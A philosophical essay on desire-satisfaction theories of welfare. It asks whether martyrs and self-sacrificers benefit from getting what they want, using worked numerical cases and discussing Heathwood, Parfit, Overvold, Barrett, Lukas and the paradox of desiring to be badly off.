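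The father therefore makes a sacrifice on either view, but in other cases the verdict depends on the view. Suppose an illness would kill him in fifteen years anyway. Those years are worth 225, so living comes to 225 − 200 = +25. Dying is then better for him by 35 if his sons' education counts, and worse by 65 if it doesn't.

The main reason for counting it is that a desire theorist doesn't require the father to know about it. Suppose he had paid the fees in some other way and was at sea, out of contact, when his son started college. A desire theorist would say that his life was going better, even though he didn't know it. If he had drowned the day before term began, his son would still have started college, and the father would have known no less about it. It is hard to see why his death should remove the benefit.

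We also tend to think that a death can be in vain. If the insurance company discovers the truth and refuses to pay, we feel sorry for the father as well as his sons. He gave up thirty years for something that never happened, and this seems to make his life sadder even though he never finds out.

The obvious objection is that nobody is left to benefit. If the benefit comes on the day his son starts college, it goes to someone who doesn't exist. If it came while the father was alive and had the wish, then how well his life was going at forty depended on something that happened four years later. That is less strange than it sounds, because snow in December can make a prediction from March correct without changing anything that happened in March. But making a correct prediction does nobody any good in March, and having a wish that later comes true may not do any good either.

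People's wishes also usually stop affecting their welfare once they no longer have them. A man who wanted to drive a train when he was six is no better off if a railway hires him at fifty, when trains bore him. The dead don't want anything, so perhaps we should treat their wishes the same way. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the father never lost interest in his sons the way the man lost interest in trains.

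If events after death can make a person's life better or worse, the most serious difficulty for a welfare calculation is that no one's welfare is ever final. Suppose an ancient soldier died so that his city would stand forever. His life would have become worse when the city fell centuries later, and someone deciding today whether to rebuild the walls would have to consider him. The dead far outnumber the living, and many of them had strong views about what should happen to their countries.

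A welfare calculation could count a wish only if it comes true while the person is alive. This would settle a person's total welfare at death, but it has strange results. Suppose a volunteer dies in an explosion at a bridge so that villagers can escape, and the last villager reaches safety an hour later. Under this rule, her escape doesn't benefit him, though it would have given him what he most wanted if he had lain unconscious for two hours before dying. It is hard to believe that two hours of unconsciousness could make such a difference to his welfare.

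Someone who holds the simplest desire theory should therefore probably count events after a person's death toward that person's welfare, and accept that people can do well or badly for centuries after they die. Anyone who finds this unbelievable has a reason to doubt that getting what one wants is enough to make one's life go better.

### A sacrifice made in a single evening

Heathwood can easily show that the father loses by his sacrifice, because he gives up so many future years. Heathwood therefore considers a harder case, in which everything happens in one evening. Alice badly wants to go to the disco with her friends on Friday night, but she thinks it would be right to help at a soup kitchen, so she goes there instead. She knows exactly what both would be like. She could leave at any time but stays, so it seems that all evening she wants to be at the kitchen more than at the disco. She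 also won't miss out on anything later because of her choice. A desire theorist apparently has to say that the kitchen was better for her and that she sacrificed nothing.

One could reply that Alice goes because she believes she ought to, not because she wants to. Heathwood mentions this reply but doesn't rely on it, because desire theory would then depend on the disputed claim that beliefs can move people to act without any desire. The reply also wouldn't cover every case. Mariqueo-Russell describes a man who gives his life to save someone he loves, knowing that this person will go on to do great harm. The man seems to act from desire and against his moral beliefs, but he is still sacrificing himself.

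Heathwood replies that the objection is based on the wrong desires, namely how much Alice wants to be at the disco when she is at the soup kitchen. How good the disco would have been for her depends on what she would have wanted once she was there.

Suppose that while she is at the kitchen, her desire to be there has a strength of 10 and her desire to be at the disco has a strength of 8. Only the first is satisfied, so her welfare for the evening is 10 − 8 = +2. At the disco, she would have wanted to dance with the person she was dancing with and to hear the song that was playing. Suppose these satisfied desires would have had a total strength of 16, and her desire to be at the kitchen would have weakened to 4. Her welfare would then have been 16 − 4 = +12. Going to the kitchen therefore leaves her 10 worse off, even though she prefers to be there the whole time.

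Alice is a problem for desire theory only if going to the disco wouldn't have changed her desires much. Suppose they would have stayed at 10 for the kitchen and 8 for the disco. The disco would then have come to 8 − 10 = −2, so the kitchen is better for her by 4, and desire theory implies that she sacrifices nothing. But in that case she would have spent the whole night at the disco wishing she were ladling soup, and would have liked almost nothing that happened there. Heathwood thinks it is then no longer very intuitive that she does worse by going to the kitchen, and he is surely right.

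Heathwood's reply is harder to accept when a whole life is at stake. A volunteer might run away from the bridge, live to seventy, and wish every day that he had stayed. If that wish were strong enough to outweigh everything else he wanted and got, including a happy marriage and grandchildren he adored, Heathwood would have to say that he was no better off for having survived, although many people would say that he had a good life with one great regret.

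Mariqueo-Russell objects instead that the account doesn't fit how many sacrifices feel. Someone might spend a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution when he could be lying in the park, and feel that he is acting against his strongest desire at that moment, whatever he might want later or somewhere else. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that he is right, because desires don't always move people in proportion to their strength. If his desire to be in the park has a strength of 10 and his desire to help has a strength of 6, he may still act on the weaker one. His welfare for the day is then 6 − 10 = −4, when going to the park would have made it 10 − 6 = +4.

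If this is right, people can voluntarily and knowingly do something other than what they most want, and the argument that the father sacrificed nothing fails at its first step. Severe depression provides some independent evidence for this. Mariqueo-Russell describes a man who wanted to be at his son's wedding so much that he prepared for it by having electroshock therapy, which he had always hated the idea of. On the day, he couldn't get out of bed, and he was heartbroken. It would be perverse to conclude that he can't really have wanted to go.

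An economist who infers preferences from choices couldn't discover any of this. He would record that the man with the leaflets preferred handing them out to lying in the park, and that the father of the groom preferred to stay in bed. This also doesn't help much with the volunteer at the bridge, who isn't struggling against a stronger wish to live. Mariqueo-Russell also accepts Heathwood's way of adding up satisfactions, by which the volunteer's death is a loss because of the years he won't have.

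### Why people admire martyrs

Other people speak of martyrs' deaths as glorious, even if martyrs usually lose by dying. *The Martyrdom Effect in Judgment* (2026) reports six experiments in which 4,861 American participants judged a man who saves members of his group from an attack. In some versions he voluntarily gives his life, and in others he saves them without dying. Participants rated both the man and his actions more highly when he died, even when he belonged to a despised group and his actions had harmful results.

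Participants were judging the man and what he did, not how well things turned out for him, so it would be a mistake to conclude that martyrdom is good for martyrs. One can think someone a hero and also think him very unlucky. *The Martyrdom Effect in Judgment* treats the fatal version as clearly worse for the man who dies, which is why its results are surprising.

A likely explanation is that people treat a sacrifice as evidence of a person's motives. According to *Morally motivated?* (2025), which reports six studies with 3,931 participants, we often can't see why someone acted, so we take his willingness to make a personal sacrifice as a sign that he acted for moral reasons. A rescuer who comes home safely, for example, might have wanted a medal. The higher ratings for men who died doing harm seem to conflict with the paper's hypothesis that sacrifice would make no difference when the motive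 was clearly immoral. But someone can fight for a bad cause out of loyalty to his friends, and perhaps the participants admired that loyalty.

If that explanation is right, people admire a martyr only if they think he lost something by dying. If his death benefited him, accepting it would be no better evidence of good motives than accepting a large fee.

Praise can also depend more on how much the helper suffers than on how much good the help does. *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* describes two studies of how people judged a volunteer doctor working in the slums. In one, the doctor's average rating was 4.21 if she endured hardship and 3.35 if she had a luxurious lifestyle. Saving forty lives instead of five raised her average only from 3.62 to 3.92. Participants in that study thought better of a doctor who suffered and saved few lives than of one who enjoyed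 herself and saved many, though the other study found no clear difference between those two. These ratings give no reason to think that hardship was good for the doctor.

Someone who agrees with Aristotle about nobility might say that acting nobly is itself a great benefit, so when we admire a martyr we are noticing something good in his life. But a man who is just as willing to die and happens to survive has acted just as nobly, and he also has the rest of his life.

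Confusing admiration with benefit could lead to a needless death. Suppose the volunteer's commander has two fuses, and either will bring the bridge down in time. The long one would let the volunteer escape, and the short one would kill him, leaving him 25 units worse off. The villagers gain 30 units either way, so the total is +30 with the long fuse and +5 with the short one. People would probably admire the volunteer more if he died, so a commander who counted their admiration as a benefit to the volunteer might give him the short fuse.

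## Separating what people want for themselves from what they want for others or a cause

Adding up the satisfactions in a whole life explains why the volunteer loses by dying, but it still counts the villagers' escape as a benefit to him because he wanted it. The escape is obviously good for the villagers, but many people doubt that it is also good for him.

Parfit gave the best-known example of the difficulty. He imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, feeling sorry for him and strongly wanting him to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit ever knowing. On the simplest desire theory, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. He thought this so implausible that we should reject the theory. Later writers sometimes set the meeting on a train, which is the setting of a similar example by James Griffin.

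People want many things that don't seem to make their own lives better when they happen. Philosophers call this the scope problem. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, distinguishes it from the problem of worthless desires, such as a wish to spend one's life counting blades of grass. Wanting a stranger to recover isn't foolish. Counting only informed preferences therefore doesn't help, since Parfit would still want the man to live if he knew all the facts. Requiring that Parfit hear the news doesn't help much either. Barrett thinks that even if Parfit kept hoping for years and then learned of the recovery, it still wouldn't seem to make him better off.

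Whether the villagers' escape counts toward the volunteer's welfare can determine whether his death raises or lowers total welfare. Suppose the escape is worth 45 to him if it counts, his remaining forty years are worth 40, and the villagers gain 30. If the escape counts, he gains 5 by dying and the total rises by 35. If it doesn't, he loses 40 and the total falls by 10.

### Requiring the person to exist

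Overvold proposed that we count a desire only if its object couldn't occur at a given time unless the person existed at that time. I can't swim in the sea tomorrow unless I exist tomorrow, so my wish to swim counts. The stranger can recover whether or not Parfit exists, so Parfit's wish doesn't count. The father who killed himself for the insurance money wanted his sons to go to college, and they could do that without him. If we set that wish aside, his death was plainly bad for him, and we can call it a sacrifice again. *Mark Overvold’s Contribution to Philosophy* (1991) calls the rule appealing, while *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991) calls it counterintuitive.

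One objection is that the rule leaves out too much. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, points out that a fan who wants nothing more than for his team to win surely benefits when it does, even though the match isn't about him. Overvold's answer is that the win makes the fan happy, and because he can't be happy without existing, his wish to be happy counts even though his wish for the win does not.

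That answer works less well when nobody finds out the truth. *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (Lukas 2010) discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a businessman whose family and colleagues only pretend to love and respect him. He is perfectly happy, but most of us think he would be better off if the respect were real. People can respect a dead man, so the respect he wants doesn't require him to exist. On Overvold's rule, it seems that only his happiness counts, which he already has.

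The rule also counts too many desires. As Barrett reports, the philosopher David Velleman objected that a person can't do his duty unless he exists, so a wish to do one's duty always counts, however much acting on it harms him. The volunteer's wish for the villagers to escape doesn't count, but a wish to do his duty by helping them escape does. It would be very strange if he could turn a loss of 40 into a gain of 5 by thinking about his duty instead of about the villagers.

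Rewording also causes trouble for Parfit's suggestion that we count only desires about one's own life. Lukas replies that Parfit could want to live in a world where the stranger is cured. That desire is about Parfit's life, but anyone who thought the original wish for the cure irrelevant will think this one irrelevant too. The reworded desire would also pass Overvold's test, as long as the cure came while Parfit was alive. Even if this is only a verbal trick, anyone who relies on the phrase "about one's own life" has to explain why it fails.

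### Sympathy and commitment

In his 1977 essay, Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment by how concern for other people affects the person who has it. Sympathy means that another person's situation directly affects your own welfare, while commitment means knowingly acting against your own interests. If hearing about torture makes you ill, you feel sympathy, and stopping the torture would help you as well as the victims. If it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment.

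The volunteer may well feel both sympathy and commitment. Perhaps he lies awake worrying about the children in the village, and knowing that they were safe would do him some good. But he also knows that he will lose forty years by saving them, and sleeping better can't make up for that. Sen's distinction explains how a person can benefit from helping others and still make a sacrifice.

We can't use Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment to calculate the volunteer's welfare, though, because Sen defined both terms by reference to welfare. To decide whether the volunteer acts from commitment, we have to know whether he expects to end up worse off, which requires some idea of what being worse off means.

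The volunteer would be insulted if someone offered him a strong sedative instead of rescuing the village, because he wants the villagers to be safe, not just to feel calm about them. The simplest approach, which counts other people's fortunes only through the feelings they cause, misses this difference and treats the sedative and the rescue as equally good for him.

### Wanting something with enthusiasm

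Heathwood's proposal begins with an ambiguity in the word "want". He takes an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who has been working indoors all morning and longs for a walk in the country. A note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and relies on his company. Gosling reluctantly goes to see him, and says afterwards that he didn't want to go at all. He must have wanted to in one sense, since nobody forced him, but he is right that in another sense he didn't, because only the walk appealed to him.

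Heathwood calls the first kind of wanting behavioural desire, which is as broad as Overvold's use of "want". The second kind is genuine attraction, in which the person finds the thing appealing and tends to think of it with pleasure. Heathwood thinks only this kind affects welfare, so Gosling's visit was a loss to him, although he chose it freely.

Heathwood introduced the distinction partly to deal with what Robert Adams called idealistic desires. A woman may tell the truth, or refuse to humiliate herself, because she cares about honesty or human dignity, though she sacrifices a great deal and helps no one else. Excluding desires about other people's welfare doesn't resolve her case, because she has no such desire. But if telling the truth doesn't appeal to her and she does it only because she thinks she should, Heathwood can say that it does her no good.

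His own example is the last slice of pizza. You want it badly, but you tell your friend that you are full, and you never regret it. Suppose your attraction to eating the slice has a strength of 8, and your attraction to your friend's eating it a strength of 2. You let your friend have the slice because you believe you ought to be unselfish, but that belief adds no attraction. If your friend gets the slice, your welfare is 2 − 8 = −6. If you eat it, your welfare is 8 − 2 = +6. You give up 12 units of welfare even though, in the behavioural sense, you do what you most want to do.

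If you were fonder of your friend, giving the slice away might be best for you. Heathwood thinks this is the right result, which is why he does not simply exclude moral and altruistic wishes. Someone who cares warmly about a friend or an ideal can be worse off when things go badly for that friend or ideal.

The distinction also shows what is wrong with measuring a desire by what someone would give up for it. At a museum, Lois overhears visitors saying how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and she agrees. She would pay more to avoid this than to get almost anything else she wants that day, and she does avoid it. But she isn't better off for having overheard the conversation. She knew she was in no danger, so she felt no real aversion. A willingness to pay a great deal, or even to die, is therefore poor evidence of how much people benefit from getting what they want.

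Heathwood accepts that a being with no attractions couldn't benefit from getting what it aims at. If it tried to win at chess without minding whether it lost, like IBM's computer Deep Blue, winning would do it no good. That fits our earlier reluctance to make paperclips for the sake of a factory without feelings.

But genuine attraction can't solve the scope problem. Parfit's sympathy for the stranger may be as warm as anything he feels about his own affairs, and Heathwood says in a note that he would handle such cases another way. Martyrs can be just as enthusiastic, so they raise the same difficulty. Suppose two men go to the same bridge, one full of love for the villagers and the other sick with dread. The first plausibly has a better last day, but it is harder to believe that the villagers' escape, after both men are dead, benefits him and not the second man.

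### For whose sake a person wants something

Barrett thinks that philosophers have left something out of their description of desire. They usually treat it as a relation between three things, D(A, x, s), in which person A wants x to happen with strength s. He adds a fourth, t, for the one for whose sake A wants it:

D(A, x, s, t)

His example is a woman who is up for an important award and accuses her father of wanting her to win for his own sake rather than hers. Whichever is true, the person who has the desire (A), what he wants (x) and perhaps how strongly he wants it (s) are the same, and only the person for whose sake he wants it (t) differs. A person can also want one thing for several people's sakes. If you and a partner will share the credit for a project, you may want it to succeed mostly for your own sake and a little for your partner's, or the other way round. Some desires may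 be for no one's sake, such as a wish that there be more beauty in the world.

Something is then good for A to the extent that A wants it for A's own sake, so we count only desires in which t = A. Suppose that 40 of the volunteer's 45 is for the villagers' sake and 5 is for his own:

D(volunteer, the villagers escape, 40, the villagers)

D(volunteer, the villagers escape, 5, the volunteer)

Only the 5 counts toward his welfare. He loses 40 − 5 = 35 by dying and the villagers gain 30, so the total falls by 5.

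This gives sensible answers in most of the cases so far. Parfit presumably wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery doesn't benefit Parfit. A person who does a costly duty usually wants to do it for other people's sake or for no one's, so doing it doesn't benefit him. But if he wants to be an upright man for his own sake, becoming one is good for him, as success in any other personal project would be. Barrett can also explain why parents do better when their children do. A mother who says "please wear a helmet for me" wants her son to be safe for her own sake as well as for his.

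If Parfit wants the stranger to recover for Parfit's own sake, Barrett replies that we need to know the story behind the desire. If the two men felt an immediate kinship, like old friends, it no longer seems odd that one man's recovery benefits the other. If there is no such story, the desire is as bizarre as wanting to count blades of grass, and a desire theorist should treat it the same way. That is reasonable, but it means the theory needs a separate answer to the problem of worthless desires.

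Barrett argues that we need the fourth place to describe the father and his daughter, whatever we think welfare is, so it isn't there just to rescue desire theory. He considers whether what the father ultimately wants could explain the case instead. A vain father might want the award only as a means to his own warm glow, and a devoted one as a means to his daughter's. But two people can both want something for itself and still differ in whose sake they want it for. If a friend's child is in danger, you may want her to survive for her sake, for her parents' sake, or for nobody's in particular, without wanting it as a means to anything. Barrett therefore takes the difference to be a basic fact about desires, as many philosophers take their strength to be, though he would accept a deeper explanation if someone found one.

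A more serious objection is that the account is circular. If wanting something for your own sake just means wanting it because it is good for you, we can't use such wants to explain what is good for you. Barrett answers that whose sake you want something for is a fact about your psychology, which doesn't depend on whether the thing is good for anyone. For example, I can want something for your sake even if it does you no good.

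The critic may then say that wanting something for someone's sake involves *thinking* that it is good for them. Barrett doubts that even this would be circular. A theory on which an act is wrong if most people believe it is wrong may be a bad theory, but it explains wrongness by facts about what people believe. He also thinks the critic is wrong about what it means to want something for someone's sake. A parent could sensibly say to a cheerful, villainous son, "I want you to be good, for your sake, even if it makes you worse off."

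But the son could say the same about himself. He might want to be good for his own sake and be sure that it will make him worse off. Barrett has to say that, as far as this desire goes, becoming good makes the son better off, whatever he thinks. People can be wrong about their own welfare, but once we accept that wanting something for a person's sake needn't be about his welfare, it is less clear why a person's wanting something for his own sake should determine his welfare.

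### What someone who cared about him would want

Counting only what people want for themselves also causes a problem when someone wants very little for himself. A revolutionary might be so devoted to his cause that he wants nothing for his own sake, not even to be free of pain. On this view, nothing could be good or bad for him, so torturing him would be no worse for him than leaving him alone, which seems wrong.

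Stephen Darwall's theory, which Barrett describes as related to his own, can support the friends' position. Darwall holds that a person's welfare is what we should want for that person's sake. On this view, the revolutionary's friends should want him to be free of pain, whether or not he cares about the pain. Someone who cares about Parfit has no reason to want a stranger's recovery for Parfit's sake. Someone who cares about the volunteer may well want him to slip away from the bridge and live to seventy.

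Connie Rosati charged this theory with circularity too, and Barrett thinks the charge may succeed here. Presumably we should want something for a friend's sake because it is good for him. If it is good for him only because we should want it, we have no way to find out what to want. The villainous son is also a problem for Darwall, because if the parents are right to want their son, for his own sake, to be good at the expense of his welfare, then what we should want for a person includes more than welfare.

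The theory would also be hard to use at the bridge. The volunteer's mother wants him to live, but his oldest friend, who loves him just as much, wants him to have the death he has chosen. The person calculating welfare has to decide which of them is right, which is more or less the question she started with.

### Accepting that every desire counts

Lukas would give up the search for a test that separates desires for oneself from desires for others or a cause. He accepts that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit, who wanted it, and that in general a satisfied desire benefits a person in proportion to its strength, whatever it is about. His example is his own wish that the number of atoms in the universe be prime. On his view, if the number is prime, his life is slightly better than it would be otherwise.

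Lukas tries to make this easier to believe by specifying what the benefit is. It consists in Parfit's wanting the recovery and its happening, which involves Parfit even though the recovery by itself has nothing to do with him. Shelly Kagan had argued that nothing can affect a person's welfare without changing his body or mind. Lukas replies that welfare is a matter of how good a life is for the person living it, and a life includes more than a body and a mind. For example, Lukas's life included living in St. Louis, even though the city was not part of him.

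Lukas also thinks that the alternatives are worse. Griffin suggested that his children's success matters to his welfare because it is one of his central aims, while a stranger's success is only something he would like. Lukas therefore imagines that Parfit makes the stranger's recovery his aim. Parfit says some encouraging words, goes off to enrol in medical school, and chokes to death. Years later the stranger remembers the words, takes his medicine and recovers. If a recovery that Parfit merely wished for did him no good, Lukas can't see why this one should. Many people will see some difference, since Parfit has now achieved something. But if that difference makes the recovery good for Parfit, then the success of a cause would also be good for a martyr who helped bring it about, since martyrs' causes are nearly always among their central aims.

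Lukas begins his explanation of why some desires seem irrelevant by pointing out that we have perhaps millions or billions of them in a lifetime. Among so many, a mild wish about a stranger would make almost no difference to Parfit's welfare, so it wouldn't be surprising if we overlooked it. But the volunteer's wish is the strongest he has, and if Lukas is right, its fulfillment may be worth more to him than forty years of life. Nobody could overlook a benefit that large, so Lukas's view is easiest to accept when the desire has little effect on welfare.

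### Four martyrs and six tests

Suppose four men are each willing to die at the bridge. The rescuer wants the villagers to be safe, for their sake. The glory-seeker wants people to remember him as a hero long after he is dead, for his own sake. The believer expects to go straight to paradise and wants this for himself. The dutiful man dreads going but thinks he must, and he wants to do his duty for no one's sake in particular. The table shows whether each man's wish would count toward his own welfare if it came true.

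| | Rescuer | Glory-seeker | Believer | Dutiful man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvold | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sen | Only so far as he feels sympathy | Yes, as self-interest | Yes, as self-interest | No |
| Heathwood | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Darwall | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Lukas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries depend on how we describe what the men want. If the rescuer wants to save the villagers *himself*, he has to exist to do it, so Overvold would have to count his wish. The Darwall row is a guess about what a caring friend should want.

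The believer's wish passes every test, but he may benefit least. A desire theorist counts his desire for paradise as satisfied only if he reaches it. If death is the end, he has lost forty years of life and gained nothing, and he would have stayed at home if he had known. So anyone calculating his welfare needs a view about whether there is an afterlife.

Overvold's rule seems to get the glory-seeker and the dutiful man backwards. Wanting glory is a more self-interested motive than wanting to do one's duty, but the rule excludes the glory and includes the duty. This is because people can praise a man who no longer exists, but he must exist to do his duty.

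Barrett's results seem the most natural of the six. If both wishes are worth 45, the glory-seeker gains 5 by dying and the rescuer loses 40, though both give up the same number of years. This fits the common feeling that the rescuer has made the greater sacrifice. It also means that if only one of them has to go, the commander should send the glory-seeker, since the total rises by 35 if he dies and falls by 10 if the rescuer does. That seems right, provided that people will remember him, since otherwise he gives up forty years and gets nothing in return.

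### What an interviewer could ask

All four men would make the same choice and might explain it in the same words. To tell them apart, an interviewer could ask how they would feel if one thing were different.

She could first ask each man to imagine that a flood will destroy the bridge tonight, making the villagers safe without him. The rescuer should be delighted, and the dutiful man relieved. The glory-seeker will be disappointed, and so will the believer if he thinks that only martyrs go straight to paradise. She can then ask those two whether they would still go if nobody ever learned who had done it, or if there were certainly no afterlife. The glory-seeker should say no to the first question and the believer to the second.

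To tell the rescuer from the dutiful man, she could ask whether they would still go if the villagers needed help but it was no longer their duty to give it. The rescuer would. The dutiful man might find it hard to imagine having no duty to people in such danger, so she should also ask whether any part of the mission appeals to him. That question matters most on Heathwood's view, and she can't answer it from behaviour alone.

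To apply Barrett's test, she has to find out for whose sake each man wants what he wants, which is harder. The father in Barrett's example wants his daughter to win the award whether he wants it for her sake or his own, so it would be better to ask him whether he would still want her to win if the award meant nothing to her than whether he hopes she will win. She could ask the volunteer whether, if the villagers died, he would feel that he had lost something himself or only that they had. If his sister lives in the village, he may honestly say both.

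People's answers about whether they want something for themselves or for others may be unreliable. A man who wants to be remembered as a hero has a reason to say that he thinks only of others, because people would admire him less if he admitted wanting admiration. Other people have mixed motives and may not know the proportions. In Joel Feinberg's example, which Lukas repeats, Judy spends thirty years building up an institution, both for the good she thinks it does and for her own glory. It collapses in disgrace a month before she dies, and her friends keep the news from her. On Barrett's view, the collapse is bad for her only to the extent that she wanted the institution to succeed for her own sake, and perhaps nobody, including Judy, could say exactly how much that was.

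A rough answer about how much of the volunteer's desire is for his own sake would often be enough to show the interviewer whether his death raises the total and whether he himself benefits. The villagers gain 30 and he loses forty years worth 40, so his death raises the total if more than 10 of the 45 assigned to his desire is for his own sake. He comes out ahead only if more than 40 of it is.

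## Handling a desire to suffer or to be badly off

The rescuer at the bridge is willing to die to save the villagers. Suppose another volunteer once betrayed the resistance and wants to suffer for it. The commander offers each man the long fuse, which would let him escape. The rescuer gladly takes it, but the penitent refuses because escaping would spare him the suffering he wants.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, distinguishes these two kinds of case. He sets aside what Adams called idealistic desires, including wishes like the rescuer's. He then considers Richard Kraut's example of a man who feels so guilty about his past crimes that he punishes himself by taking an arduous, boring and insignificant job, and becomes miserable. A desire theorist only has to explain how the rescuer can lose by getting what he wants. The guilty man is a harder case because he wants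 the loss itself, so on a desire theory getting it should do him some good.

The calculation depends on exactly what the man wants. If he wants a particular hardship, such as the dull job itself, we count that desire like any other. Heathwood points out that being bored involves wanting to do something else, so the job frustrates the man's desires every day. Suppose these frustrations come to 20. If he wants the job with a strength of 10, his total is −10. If he wants it with a strength of 30, his total is +10, and his penance is good for him. That may be true of a monk who is content in his hair shirt. But someone who wanted to be badly off would be disappointed, because he wanted the total itself to be low.

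### When the total has no consistent value

Bradley (2007), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, imagines a man called Epimenides who has only two desires. He wants an apple with a strength of 5 and doesn't get one. He also wants his life to go badly, with a strength of 10. We can try both answers to the question of whether he gets this second wish:

- If he does, his total is −5 + 10 = +5. His life goes well, so he doesn't get his wish.
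- If he doesn't, his total is −5 − 10 = −15. His life goes badly, so he does get his wish.

Each answer implies the other, so on the simplest desire theory there is no figure to enter for him.

Epimenides has only two desires to keep the arithmetic short, and the same thing can happen to someone with thousands. Let b be the balance of all a person's other desires and s the strength of his desire to be badly off, and let "badly" mean a total below zero. He can consistently get his wish only if b + s is below zero, which means that b is less than −s. He can consistently fail to get it only if b − s is zero or more, which means that b is at least s. So there is no consistent answer exactly when

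−s ≤ b < s

For Epimenides, b is −5 and s is 10, which is inside the range. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, describes someone outside the range. He wants to be badly off with a strength of 10, but can't resist eating some salty peanuts, which he wants with a strength of 20. If his wish to be badly off came true, his total would be 20 + 10 = 30, which contradicts the wish. If it doesn't come true, his total is 20 − 10 = 10, so he is doing well, though frustrated about it, and there is no contradiction.

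The range gets wider as the desire gets stronger, so the people who most want to be badly off are the most likely to have no total. Outside the range, the desire moves a person's welfare towards zero. It lowers the peanut eater's welfare by 10. But if the guilty man's other desires add up to −20, a desire of strength 10 to be badly off raises his welfare to −10. This is a strange result, because he is less badly off for wanting to be badly off.

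A martyr who wants his death to be a real sacrifice can cause this problem, though an ordinary martyr who wants only to save the village doesn't. Suppose that, apart from his wish for a sacrifice, living would be worth 40 to the first martyr and dying would be worth 0. If the wish has a strength of 15, dying is worth 15, so he loses 25 and gets the sacrifice he wanted. If it has a strength of 45 and he gets his wish, dying is worth 45, which is better for him than living, so it isn't a sacrifice. If he doesn't get his wish, dying is worth −45, which is a sacrifice, so he would get his wish after all.

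Bradley shows that other theories have the same problem if they make welfare depend on whether a person's attitudes match the facts. Fred Feldman suggested a form of hedonism on which pleasure is worth more when the person is pleased about something true. Suppose a pleasure is worth 20 if its object is true and 10 if it is false. A man has a pain worth −15, and his only pleasure is in the thought that his life is bad. If the thought is true, his total is +5, so his life is good and the thought is false. If the thought is false, his total is −5, so his life is bad and the thought is true. Theories that count achievement or true belief as good in itself have similar problems with people who aim to live badly or believe that they do. Simple hedonism avoids this because it counts a pleasure equally whether or not its object is true. But for the same reason, a simple hedonist has to say that life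 in Nozick's experience machine could be very good.

### Leaving some desires out

The easiest solution would be a rule that excludes the desire to be badly off. Counting only rational or moral desires might not exclude it, as Bradley's example of Jeff shows. Jeff has done some very bad things. He also has a strong sense of justice, though it comes and goes, and on reflection he wants his life to go badly. We might think better of him for wanting this, and even say that he ought to want it.

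A desire theorist could reply that Jeff wants a bad life only for the sake of justice, and that only intrinsic desires count. But then his desire for justice counts. If his life goes badly, justice is done, and satisfying that desire may raise his total welfare above zero. Also, not everyone who wants a bad life has a further reason. Skow imagines a self-loathing man in a bar who says that he wants his welfare to be negative, and not merely because he deserves punishment.

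Another rule would exclude desires about one's own desires. Bradley objects that a smoker may want to stop wanting to smoke, and a desire theorist should say that she is better off when she stops wanting to. Ignoring her wish merely to avoid a paradox would be arbitrary.

Excluding only desires about one's whole life doesn't help either. Bradley describes someone who lives for two days. On Tuesday he wants only that Wednesday not go well for him, and on Wednesday he wants only that Tuesday went well. If his Tuesday desire is satisfied, Tuesday goes well, which satisfies his Wednesday desire. Wednesday then goes well too, so his Tuesday desire isn't satisfied after all. If his Tuesday desire isn't satisfied, Tuesday goes badly, so Wednesday does too, and his Tuesday desire is satisfied.

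Skow gives a version with two people. Ann wants only that Ben be well off, and Ben wants only that Ann be badly off. If Ann is well off, her desire is satisfied, so Ben is well off. But then Ben's desire is satisfied too, so Ann is badly off. If Ann is badly off, Ben's desire is satisfied and he is well off, which satisfies Ann's desire and makes her well off. So a calculation that excludes people's desires about their own welfare can still fail to give these two consistent totals.

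### Denying that anyone can have the desire

Heathwood's reply works well for cases outside the range. He says that satisfying a desire to be badly off is good in itself, like satisfying any other desire, but that this can happen only to someone whose frustrated desires outweigh that good. The guilty man gets one thing he wants but misses out on a great many others, so his misery is consistent with desire theory.

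Heathwood argues that the paradox of desiring to be badly off isn't specifically about welfare. If someone's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied, that desire is satisfied if and only if it isn't, whatever we think welfare is. Everyone needs a solution to this puzzle, so a desire theorist can use whatever solution is found. One possible solution is that nobody can have such a desire.

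Bradley answers that a hedonist can avoid Heathwood's puzzle by denying that the odd desire it involves is possible, while still allowing that people can want to be badly off. A desire theorist who gives the same reply has to deny that Epimenides can want his life to go badly, but that desire seems perfectly intelligible.

Skow considers how one might defend the denial. If having a desire means being disposed to bring about some possible situations rather than others, there must be a consistent way to sort situations into those the person wants and those he doesn't. When there isn't one, he doesn't have the desire, even if he sincerely says he does. Perhaps the man in the bar really wants all his ordinary desires to be frustrated.

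The peanut eater makes this hard to believe. As he eats, his desire for peanuts weakens, and once its strength falls below 10 he is inside the range. He would then have to stop wanting to be badly off, or at least start wanting something slightly different, although as far as he can tell only his appetite has changed.

Some philosophers think that people can want only what seems good to them. According to *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, Donald Davidson wrote that this claim has "an air of self-evidence", while Michael Stocker called it "clearly and simply false". Even if Davidson is right, Jeff can want his life to go badly, because a bad life seems just to him.

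### Letting a desire be partly satisfied

Skow's own solution is to let desires be satisfied to different degrees, from 1 for complete satisfaction to −1 for complete frustration. Each desire then adds its strength multiplied by this degree. In the simplest version, a person's welfare W can't rise above some maximum M or fall below −M, and his desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree −W/M. His welfare is therefore

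W = b − s × W/M, which gives W = bM/(M + s)

If M is 40, Epimenides is slightly badly off, with a welfare of −5 × 40/50 = −4. This satisfies his wish to be badly off to degree 0.1, which adds 1 to the −5 from the missing apple.

The paradox arose because the wish added 10 if his total was below zero and took away 10 if it wasn't. If its effect instead changes gradually as his welfare rises, the two sides of the equation must be equal at some point. So Skow needs to assume only that there are no sudden jumps, not a maximum or a straight line.

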